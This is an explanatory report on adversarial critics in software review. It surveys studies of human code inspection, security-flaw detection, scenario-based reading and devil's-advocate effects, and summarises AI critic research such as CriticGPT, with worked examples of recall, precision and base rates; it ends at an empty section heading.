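# Adversarial critics in software review: do they find the serious bugs that ordinary review misses?

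## What an adversarial critic is and how its value is measured

In code review, a second person reads a change to a piece of software before the change joins the main codebase. Teams use review to catch bugs, keep code readable and spread knowledge of how the code works. An adversarial critic is a reviewer, human or AI, whose narrower job is to find what is wrong with the code or with another reviewer's judgement of it. An ordinary reviewer, whether a colleague or a general-purpose review tool, comments on whatever seems worth a comment and approves the change if nothing looks wrong.

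Critics have become more attractive as AI systems write code faster than people can read it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the amount of code in each change a person merged there more than doubled in a year, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Hurried reviewers may miss serious bugs, and a critic told to attack the code might catch them. It is hard to establish whether the critic would catch more of them than an extra ordinary reviewer would.

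### From pull request to merge

A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which reviewers usually see as a list of the lines the author adds and removes (the "diff"). On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer ends a review by choosing comment, approve or request changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A project's administrators can require approvals before anyone merges. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, approvals from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, do not count toward the requirement. However, a request for changes blocks a merge only if the project has set a rule for this, and owners and administrators can merge without any approval. A bug that passes review is called an escaped bug, and someone has to find it later.

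*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a one-line change to a production service. The change looked routine, the kind that normally gets a quick approval, but it would have broken the service's authentication. An AI review tool flagged it as critical, and the engineer fixed it before merge and said afterwards that they would not have caught it alone. Anthropic sells the tool, and one success is not enough to estimate how often it catches such bugs. The case is still a fair example of the kind of bug at issue, which is easy to miss when reading the code and obvious once someone points it out.

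### Where a critic can stand

The most obvious place for an adversarial critic is next to the ordinary reviewer, attacking the code. Given the one-line change, the critic would check who would lose or gain the ability to log in if it shipped. Anthropic's tool runs several agents in parallel over the diff and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem.

A critic can also attack the review. It can try to refute another reviewer's findings, which can remove false alarms, or try to show that an approval came too easily, which can uncover missed bugs. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a step of the first kind, which checks each candidate bug against the code's actual behaviour before anyone sees it. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) use a separate critic agent to challenge the reviewer's text while the code stays frozen. The agent that wrote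 the code may edit it only once the reviewer and critic have settled on a review.

In a debate, two agents argue opposite sides of a question, such as whether a change is safe to merge, and a judge (a person or another model) decides between them. The hope is that weighing an argument about a bug is easier than finding the bug.

A red team attacks the finished, running system as an outside attacker would, and its members may never read the diff. Working on the running software lets them find faults that appear only when several harmless-looking changes interact. However, they start late, when the bug is already in the codebase and may have reached users.

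Anthropic's tool never approves or blocks a pull request, so its findings have no effect until a person believes them and acts on them. Meta's system, RADAR, lets many of the changes it rates as low-risk merge without human review. Its AI reviewer accepts a change automatically only if its stated confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign of risk. If it misses a bug in one of these changes, no human reviewer can catch it before release.

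### Safety-critical bugs and their stand-ins

A safety-critical bug is a defect that can cause serious harm or disable a safeguard. The definition includes safeguards to cover monitors and alarms, which do nothing dangerous themselves. Under NASA's *SWE-205*, software is safety-critical if it meets any one of five criteria. These include mitigating a hazard, as well as detecting a hazardous state, reporting it and taking corrective action. NASA wrote the criteria for its own missions, but a program that watches an AI agent and halts it when it misbehaves fits them well.

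Very little research measures safety-critical bugs directly. Most of the evidence instead concerns security flaws or bugs that somebody has labelled severe. The *safety* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A security flaw may threaten none of these, and they may be threatened by a bug that involves no attacker.

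Severity labels also have problems. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade the severity of the bugs in their benchmark. Its agreement with human graders was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.90 only after they merged four grades into two. Severity labels also don't capture how easily a bug is noticed. Users tend to complain about a severe bug in a web service, but a monitor that can no longer fire looks the same as one with nothing to report.

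### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of the real bugs that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of the reviewer's reported bugs that are real. If a set of changes contains 10 bugs and a critic reports 20, of which 8 are real, its recall is 8/10 and its precision 8/20. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here that gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.53.

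The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, which guards against rewarding a critic that flags every change. Such a critic has perfect recall, but if one change in a hundred is faulty, its precision is 0.01 and its F1 about 0.02. A plain average would give it about 0.5. This problem also arises in practice. In *RTLReviewBench*, a test of AI reviewers on hardware-design code, Mahmud (2026) warns that a model that rejects nearly every change gets credit for most of the bugs, even where the fault it names does not exist. We therefore learn almost nothing from a recall figure without a false-alarm figure.

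F1 also has a weakness, because it weights precision and recall equally and few teams value them equally. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Amazon's Prime Video to flag risky changes for human review. They favoured recall because a missed risky change does more harm than an unnecessary review. The same preference seems right for safeguards, at least until there are so many alarms that people stop reading them. Yang and colleagues account for reviewers' limited attention with "recall@k", which credits a critic with a bug only if the bug appears among its top k findings.

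A review comment can be worth reading even if it has nothing to do with a serious bug. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) scores usefulness and defect detection separately. One commercial tool's comments were useful 78% of the time, although it found only 8.1% of the known defects.

### Three kinds of test material

To score a critic, researchers need code whose bugs they already know.

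Researchers can plant the bugs themselves, in any number and of any kind, including kinds too rare to collect. They can also show a critic the same code with and without the bug, which makes false alarms easy to count. But planted bugs tend to be easy to find. Mahmud gave twelve models the same 42 designs with real bugs and with small artificial mutations. The models missed the real bugs in 28 of 504 attempts and the artificial ones in 9 of 504. Mahmud's plausible explanation is that a mutation changes one visible symbol, whereas the real bugs, mostly failures of code-writing models, were in code generated to look right. Bugs planted by language models can be even more obvious. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) cites examples from an earlier benchmark in which a comment in the code points out the bug. Scoring also assumes that the original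 code had no bugs, so a model that finds a real older one is marked down, a limitation *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) acknowledges in its own method.

Critics can also be tested on bugs from real projects that human reviewers caught before merge. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) scores AI reviewers on the issues that people flagged in real pull requests. Such tests can show whether an AI could stand in for a human reviewer, but not whether it finds bugs that human reviewers miss, because human reviewers found every bug in the test. Raw review comments also make a poor answer key. Many are about naming or taste, and if a critic reports a real bug that nobody mentioned, the report is counted as a false alarm. When Yang and colleagues took a sample of 8,639 comment threads and removed everything that was not a bug, 865 remained.

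Escaped bugs come closest to measuring what ordinary review misses. Researchers collect them by taking a later fix and using the version history to find the pull request that had last changed the lines it fixed. The critic then reviews that pull request without being told that it contains a bug. The tracing goes wrong fairly often, because the last person to change a line may only have tidied it, so Yang and colleagues had a model check each link and discarded more than a third of them. Pereira and colleagues also drop bugs that a model judges impossible to infer from the code, so the remaining bugs are easier to find than escaped bugs in general. For safeguards, the most important limit is that a bug enters the set only if someone eventually notices it, and a bug that silently disables a monitor may never be noticed.

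Neither kind of historical material is much use for measuring precision. Each pull request typically comes with one known defect, so when a critic reports something else, it takes further checking to tell whether that is a false alarm or a second real bug. Comparisons with human reviewers also need care. Half the bugs in Yang and colleagues' public benchmark were caught before merge and half escaped, so human reviewers score 50% on it by construction, whatever their skill.

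### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes for review and 1% of them contain a serious bug. A critic finds 80% of those bugs and wrongly flags 10% of the clean changes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms are real, about 7%, so someone has to read around thirteen alarms to find each serious bug. The critic is still useful, because a change that it passes has a 0.2% chance of containing a serious bug, compared with 1% before the critic's review. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and clean changes, the same critic would have a precision of 89%. Precision figures from balanced tests like Mahmud's matched pairs therefore do not apply to daily work.

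Better detection would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the critic found all 10 bugs, that share would be 9%. If it found no more bugs than before but flagged 1% of clean changes rather than 10%, the share would be 45%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did this calculation for systems that watch computers for break-ins and concluded that the false-alarm rate is their limiting factor. Axelsson also expected that a guard who hears mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

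At Prime Video, about 5% of changes led to a recorded incident. When Kurup and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, to pick out the risky changes without examples, its recall was 0.79 and its precision 0.135. A conventional classifier that they trained on the company's own records reached a precision of 0.93 at about the same recall, so a detector can be precise even when bugs are rare.

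This arithmetic is also why designers add a second agent to attack the first one's findings. In the example, if the second agent threw out nine in ten of the false alarms and one of the eight real bugs, about 17 alarms would remain, 7 of them real. The team would have a list worth reading, but one more serious bug would reach production.

### What to compare a critic with

Suppose a team with one ordinary reviewer adds an adversarial critic that runs on a different AI model, and the two together find more bugs. The adversarial role isn't necessarily the reason. The gain might come from the extra review, or from using a second model that misses different bugs than the first.

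Separating these effects takes more than a before-and-after comparison. Adding a second ordinary reviewer that uses the same model as the first measures the effect of the extra effort. Replacing that second reviewer with a critic that uses the same model and costs the same to run changes only the instruction, so any gain over the ordinary reviewer comes from the role. Measuring the effect of difference requires changing the reviewer while keeping the instruction fixed. The new reviewer could be a different model from the one that wrote the code (cross-model review) or a model that has not seen the conversation in which the code was written (fresh-context review). For human reviewers, the comparison should match hours instead of cost.

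Few experiments do all of this. Qiu and Gill include a suitable baseline of two ordinary reviewers, which matches the number of agents in their reviewer-critic pair. But the ordinary reviewers each read the code once, while the reviewer and critic may go through five rounds on each version of it, so the effort is not matched. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, use the same model when they compare one agent with several, but for review comments they score qualities such as clarity and relevance, not bugs found.

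In Yang and colleagues' tests on bugs caught before merge, one pass by a single agent cost $1.50 and a pool of five reviews from the same model cost $8.07. Asking the single agent for a fuller list cost $1.36 and found slightly more of the bugs than the pool did. Asking for a fuller list is not the same as telling an agent to be adversarial, but the result shows that a change of wording can make a large difference without a second agent.

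Even at equal cost, finding more bugs doesn't show that an adversarial critic has better judgement. A reviewer told to find fault will probably report more, and so find more real bugs along with more false ones. The instruction may have made the critic more willing to report problems without making it better at recognising bugs. Evidence of better judgement would be higher recall at the same number of false alarms, or fewer false alarms at the same recall.

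## Human reviewers: what they miss, and what changes when one is told to attack

Early code review was closer to an attack on the code than most review is today. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes formal inspections at IBM, in which a small group went through a design or piece of code looking only for errors. Today's reviewer usually reads a change alone, when there is time, and may comment on anything from bugs to variable names.

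### From inspection meetings to comments on a diff

Fagan recommended a group of about four: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. Each first studied the material alone, along with a ranking of the kinds of error found in recent inspections. At the meeting one of them, usually the coder, paraphrased the design aloud and covered every branch at least once while the others asked questions. As soon as someone recognised an error, the moderator recorded its type and severity and the group moved on. Fagan did not want them to discuss solutions, because a team works best with one objective at a time. The author then fixed the errors and the moderator checked the fixes. If more than 5% of the material had changed, the group inspected all of it again.

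At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a COBOL program of 4,439 statements. Inspections of its design and code found 82% of the errors known by the end of its first six months in use. However, this was one small program, and the total excludes any errors that nobody had noticed by then. At IBM, Fagan also compared inspections with walk-throughs, a less formal kind of group reading, and the inspected code had 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in later testing. A later experiment compared inspection with two other methods on programs that were already fairly reliable. Inspection found the most errors, but none of the methods found more than half of the known ones.

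Inspections also took a lot of time. Fagan's planning figures for systems code were 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 lines an hour for the meeting. At that pace, four people would spend a total of about 18 hours on a 300-line change, not including fixes. Most organisations have since moved to a lighter process, in which people read the diff in a review tool and leave comments.

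Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this lighter process at Microsoft in 2012. They surveyed 873 programmers, and the most common main reason for reviewing code was finding defects, which 44% gave. They also sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject. Only 78, or 14%, were about defects, and most of those pointed out simple slips in logic, such as an unhandled corner case. Suggestions for cleaner or more readable code made up 29%, and five comments concerned security.

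These shares don't measure how many bugs the reviewers missed, since reviewers find few defects to comment on in good code. The interviews are more worrying. One senior developer had seen reviews in which someone "commented on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues". Others admitted that they looked for the obvious bugs when they did not know the code well. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects took more understanding of the change than anything else they wanted from review. Most (82%) also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, and the main difference was that it went deeper. A critic who does not know the code lacks that understanding, whatever instructions they are given.

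### Security flaws that reviewers miss

In one experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers did not reliably do better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of them may have found more only because they were more willing to report code as vulnerable.

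Detection also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a Java change to a system that manages employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security. Eighty reviewers got a version open to SQL injection, in which the program pastes outside input straight into a database query, so an attacker can supply text that changes what the query does. The other 66 got a version that accepts a number without checking it, so a user can gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and the same kind of fix works for both. Yet 65% of reviewers found the SQL injection and only 21% found the unchecked number.

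Braz and colleagues attribute the gap to SQL injection being a textbook attack. Developers learn to recognise a query built from pasted text, but an unchecked number looks harmless until someone imagines how to abuse it.

The researchers then told the reviewers that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it. Of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number, only 7 did. That left 60 reviewers, 41% of the total, who still hadn't found the flaw. Some of them had mistaken an ordinary corner-case error for the vulnerability. The researchers had planted that error to check that people were taking the task seriously, and eight reviewers whose code had the unchecked number said they had confused the two.

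The improvement after the warning is probably larger than an adversarial role would produce. These reviewers knew that the code was faulty, which a critic in daily work does not. They also got a second look at the code, and no comparison group reread it without the warning. Still, the improvement was greater for the flaw open to a famous attack. Almost half of the reviewers who had missed that flaw found it after the warning, compared with about one in eight of those who had missed the flaw whose attack they had to work out for themselves.

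Experiments like this one use short pieces of unfamiliar code. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) instead studied Google's Chromium OS, a large project where every change needs review. They collected 516 reviews in which someone caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. As in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the ratio reflects how the researchers built the sample, so it doesn't give an overall detection rate. The sample is more useful for comparing kinds of defect.

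| Kind of security defect | Caught in review | Missed in review |
|---|---|---|
| Call to a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty synchronisation | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 |
| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |
| Failure to verify that data are authentic | 0 | 13 |

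Reviewers did well on defects visible in a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function. They did badly when they had to understand how distant parts of the program fit together or imagine how it would handle hostile input. Defects in access control and authentication fall in this second group, which matters for safeguards because many of them consist of such checks.

Some of the contrast may come from how Paul and colleagues found the caught defects. They searched review comments for 105 keywords, including "race", "deadlock" and "strcpy" (an unsafe function), so defects with an obvious name were more likely to enter the sample. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the list also included "permission" and "privilege", and the search still found only eight access-control defects that reviewers had caught.

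Paul and colleagues also looked for features of a review that were associated with catching the defect. Reviewers were more likely to miss defects in changes spread over many directories. They did better on files they had often reviewed before, but those who had done more reviews overall did slightly worse, perhaps because they were tired or in a hurry. If the author had marked the change as a bug fix, the odds of catching the defect were 4.55 times as high. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that reviewers read bug fixes with extra caution.

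In the Chromium OS study, the number of reviewers made no detectable difference. A project may well assign more reviewers to its hardest changes, which would hide a real benefit. Braz and colleagues cite several studies that linked having more reviewers to more secure software, and one study of the Chromium project that contradicts them. Still, the Chromium OS result gives some reason to doubt that one more ordinary reviewer would have caught much of what the others missed.

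### What an instruction to look for security problems changes

If reviewers miss flaws partly because they are thinking about something else, telling them what to think about should help. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues came closest to testing this directly in *Less is More* (2022). They gave 150 people a 160-line Java change that handled user registration and contained two planted vulnerabilities. When the database reported an error, the program logged the failed query, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

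The researchers assigned the reviewers at random to four groups. One group got no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the second group's instructions plus a security checklist, either a general one of 22 items or a short one of seven that were all relevant to this change.

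| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. Averaged over the two flaws, reviewers had a 12% chance of finding one without instructions and a 54% chance with the instruction alone, which is between four and five times as high. This is still a large effect for an instruction that takes seconds to read. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for time spent on the review, so extra effort is unlikely to be the main cause.

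The reviewers' accounts suggest that the instruction changed what they paid attention to. In the group without instructions, nine people said they missed the leak because they were focusing on something other than security. Only one person in the instructed group gave that reason. The only uninstructed reviewer who found the leak worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Three other uninstructed reviewers said finding the MD5 problem was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed a separate security assessment would deal with it.

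Instructions have a similar effect on people who write code. Braz and colleagues cite an experiment with 40 students. None of the 20 who got an ordinary programming task stored passwords securely, but 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved at least some security.

But attention doesn't help people who lack the relevant knowledge. More than half of the instructed reviewers still missed the leak, and about four in ten missed the MD5 problem, most often because they did not know that MD5 was unsafe. The checklists did not make up for this missing knowledge, even though both contained items that pointed to the two flaws. One reviewer with a checklist considered the choice of algorithm and judged it good. A few others read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large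 one seems unlikely. In earlier research on ordinary defects, some researchers found that checklists helped, while others found no difference from reading without a method.

Braz and colleagues scored reviewers only on the two planted flaws, which limits how far their study supports adversarial critics. The instructed reviewers may also have raised more false alarms, as did the developers who found more vulnerabilities in the web application. The researchers had tried to remove every other problem from the code, so the study could not show whether reviewers looking for security flaws overlook ordinary bugs. A critic that finds more vulnerabilities but fewer logic errors might not be an improvement for every team.

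The instruction was also quite mild. The reviewers learned which subject to think about, and both flaws belonged to that subject, but nobody told them to assume the code was broken or to try to break it. A team that worries about password leaks can give its critic the same kind of hint. It's much harder to give a useful hint about a kind of bug nobody on the team has thought of.

### Giving each reader something to make

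A reviewer can tick off a checklist item without thinking hard about it. In the 1990s, researchers tried a more demanding approach called scenario-based reading, in which each reviewer follows a written procedure for finding one kind of problem. They tested it mostly on requirements documents, which are written before the program and describe what it should do.

In a 1995 experiment, Porter, Votta and Basili gave some readers a procedure focused on inconsistent data types, on safety properties, or on ambiguous or missing information. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports that these readers were about 35% better at detecting defects than readers who used a checklist or no set method, and that the checklist was no better than having no method. The narrow focus did not make readers worse at finding other kinds of defect, which eases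 the worry that security reviewers will overlook ordinary bugs.

Basili and colleagues developed a variant, perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the perspective of someone who will use the document. One acts as the developer and drafts a high-level design from the requirements, another acts as the user and writes a user manual, and a third acts as the tester and writes tests. The team then pools the defects its members noticed while doing these tasks.

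The tester's procedure shows how this works. For each requirement, the tester makes up a test that would show whether a program meets it, and answers five questions while doing so:

1. Is there enough information to identify what to test and to write reasonable test cases?
2. Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
3. Will the test yield the correct value in the correct units?
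4. Could the person who implements the requirement read it differently, and would that change the test?
5. Does the requirement make sense, given what the tester knows about the application?

Suppose the requirements for a parking garage state that the gate opens when a space is free. The sentence seems clear to someone only reading it. A tester who has to write down the expected result will eventually ask what happens when one space is left and two cars arrive at different gates. If the document gives no answer, the tester has found a defect.

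Basili and colleagues tested the technique on volunteer software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. The documents contained planted defects, such as the 27 in a 16-page specification for a parking garage. Each developer first reviewed documents with the usual method, then learned the new technique and applied it to different documents. The researchers formed simulated teams by pooling the findings of one reader from each perspective. These teams found significantly more of the defects than teams that used the usual method.

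Everyone used the usual method first, because people who had learned the new technique might have kept using it unintentionally. Practice could therefore account for some of the improvement. The simulated teams also never met, but Basili and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which meetings added little because teams lost about as many defects as they gained.

Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed results. Porter and Votta repeated the 1995 experiment with professional developers in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, and scenarios again did better than checklists. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) studied perspective-based reading with graduate students and found no significant difference in the defects covered by the designer, tester and user perspectives. This undermines the main argument for combining perspectives, which is that readers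 with different perspectives find different defects. The benefit may come from making readers work actively with the document, whichever perspective they take.

If so, it might carry over to code, even though requirements and code contain different kinds of defect. An adversarial critic who must produce an input that breaks the program also has to make something. That task might have helped the reviewers who saw an unchecked number but didn't consider it a problem, since they would have had to ask which number an attacker would choose. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

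### Independent teams

Organisations that build dangerous or expensive systems often give the critic's job to people outside the project. NASA has a separate programme for this, called independent verification and validation (IV&V). Its staff check that a mission's software meets its requirements and that those requirements fit the mission's needs.

Besides not having written the code, the IV&V team forms its own understanding of the system and chooses its own methods, so that it does not inherit the developers' assumptions. It reports to managers outside the project and decides for itself what to examine. The project also does not control the team's budget, since a project manager who is behind schedule could otherwise cut the checks to save money. Weaker forms of independence are common. Fagan's moderator came from an unrelated project for objectivity, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory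 often used product-assurance staff as moderators when it adapted Fagan's inspections.

These arrangements protect critics from pressure, and the argument for them is sensible, but the controlled evidence that they find more serious bugs is weak. In a good test, similar projects would be randomly assigned to have an independent team or not. NASA instead gives IV&V to the missions where a software failure would do most harm, which also tend to have complicated software. If those missions had more defects than others, we would learn little about IV&V. We also can't measure its effect by counting the problems that an independent team reports, because the project's own testers might have found many of them later.

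Independence may also have a drawback. The programmers in Bacchelli and Bird's survey said that reviewers who know the files give deeper feedback. In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to catch security defects if they had reviewed the same file before, or if they and the author had reviewed each other's work, and an outsider has done neither. Outsiders may still be useful because they don't share all of the author's assumptions, but they need time to learn the system, and a team that brings them in for a quick look before release will probably get shallow criticism.

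Security red teams have a similar problem with evidence. A successful break-in shows that a flaw exists, but not that a careful reviewer would have missed it. A failed attempt is even harder to interpret, because the attackers may have run out of time or ideas. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner reviewed the source code of nine implementations of one web application by hand. They also ran an automated penetration-testing tool, which probes a running application without seeing its code. The manual review found more vulnerabilities, but the tool found some that the review had missed. This suggests that a team with a good reviewer can still gain from attacking the running system. The comparison doesn't settle which method is stronger, because a skilled human attacker could do much better than an automated tool.

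### Assigned and sincere dissent

A critic may also improve a decision by making other people think harder. Psychologists and management researchers have studied this effect in groups, often by assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the plan under discussion. In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Schwenk found that people made better decisions when they heard a devil's advocate's critique than when they had only an expert's recommendation. This supports the idea of an adversarial critic, since the advocates improved decisions even though they had been told to object.

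In a study by Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), some groups had a member who sincerely disagreed with the majority, and others had a member who played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenters prompted the other members to come up with more and better solutions than the devil's advocates did. One plausible reason is that people don't feel they have to answer someone who is only playing a part. They can tell themselves that they have considered the other side and keep their original view.

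The two results are compatible because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no critic at all, while Nemeth and colleagues compared a devil's advocate with a sincere critic. A team that has no dissenters may therefore gain from appointing a devil's advocate, but it would probably gain more from a colleague who really thinks the change is unsafe and feels free to say so.

It is less clear how much of this applies to code. The groups in such experiments usually discuss questions without a checkable answer, so a dissenter can influence them only by argument. In code review, a critic can often demonstrate the bug. If someone shows that a negative number gives an employee extra holiday, it doesn't matter whether they already believed the bug existed or looked for it because a manager told them to. The reviewers in the *Less is More* experiment had no doubts of their own about the code, but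 a simple instruction still made them far better at finding its flaws.

A reviewer's sincerity matters more when no quick test can settle an objection, such as a claim that an access check is in the wrong place or that a rare failure is serious enough to delay a release. The author may discount the objection if the reviewer objects to every change out of duty. The same could happen with an AI critic that always reports a problem. An appointed critic can reduce the risk of being discounted by backing each objection with a failing test or a worked example where possible, and by approving changes that have nothing wrong with them.

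## Models trained or prompted to find faults in code

Developers of an AI critic choose which critiques training rewards, so they have more control over the quality of its objections than a manager has over those of an appointed devil's advocate. OpenAI began training critics because people were finding it hard to judge what its models wrote.

### Critics of summaries

OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This method fails when the raters cannot see what is wrong with an answer.

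In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave people criticisms written by a model. They worked mainly with summaries rather than code. The model received a passage, a question about it and an answer, and had to identify a flaw in the answer. In one example, the answer set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game.

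A model was trained to imitate human-written critiques of summaries. People who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Some of the summaries were deliberately misleading, and people with the model's help found the intended flaw in those 50% more often.

When asked for a critique, this model always produced one, even if the answer was perfect. Saunders and colleagues therefore also trained it to judge whether an answer contained any flaw and whether a critique was valid and helpful. The first judgment could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique, and the second to decide whether to show the critique to anyone.

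They also compared how well the models detected flawed answers with how well they explained the flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between detection and explanation shrank with model size. A code critic with the same gap might rate a change as suspicious without giving the author anything specific to check.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

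McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4-family model. It read a question and ChatGPT's answer, usually a short piece of Python, and attached comments to the lines it flagged as wrong.

Most of the critic's training data came from a procedure the researchers called tampering. A contractor edited a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it in review. Contractors could try out an existing critic while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it still made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

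The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. Having planted the bug, the contractor could easily tell which critiques had caught it. Raters without a known bug to look for often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, probably for this reason.

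The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a contractor would rank a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored higher. The bug descriptions influenced the critic indirectly, by helping the contractors rank critiques correctly.

McAleese and colleagues also added a search that runs each time the critic reviews something. Each comment in a critique starts with a quotation from the code, so the search can force another comment by opening a new quotation. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces a further quotation in each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest value of

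reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.4. With a length bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique wins, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one wins, 2.9 to 2.6. A larger bonus therefore favors more thorough critiques, which also contain more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The reward model limits this effect by giving low scores to critiques padded with weak comments. The researchers could change the bonus without retraining the critic, but they did not know which value would help raters most.

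### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

In one test, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", so it would also accept files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out the flaw and suggested a safer check. In the same review, it warned of possible vulnerabilities because the function opened files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues list this warning among the issues whose severity CriticGPT overstated.

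CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT with a suitable prompt both caught far more planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because they did not know some of the libraries. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the models would compare with a maintainer who knows the code well.

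On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human critique in 63% of cases and to ChatGPT's in 63%. An earlier rater had already caught all of these errors. The percentages measure preference for the whole critique, not the share of bugs found.

Without the added search, CriticGPT was less thorough than ChatGPT on the natural errors, partly because it had learned from training on planted bugs to leave out types of error that contractors rarely planted. A critic that a team trains on its own planted bugs might likewise learn to leave out the types that the team rarely plants.

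Another experiment came closer to testing what ordinary review misses. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers this much only 6% of the time.

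CriticGPT found hundreds of errors that had passed a human check. But the two percentages have different bases, since the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Reviewers did not confirm a serious problem in about three-quarters of those answers, and some reviewers may have accepted wrong criticisms in the rest.

The researchers then tested teams by giving contractors CriticGPT's comments to edit. The contractors often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and more thorough than those of contractors working alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques but more than the unassisted contractors' critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this figure too measures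 which critiques were preferred, not how many bugs they found.

Seeing the critic's comments on each solution did not significantly help contractors with difficult competition problems. They were shown two solutions, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. The researchers had found problems this hard by sampling ChatGPT's solutions many times, but the critic got only one attempt at each.

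### From a research critic to a deployed reviewer

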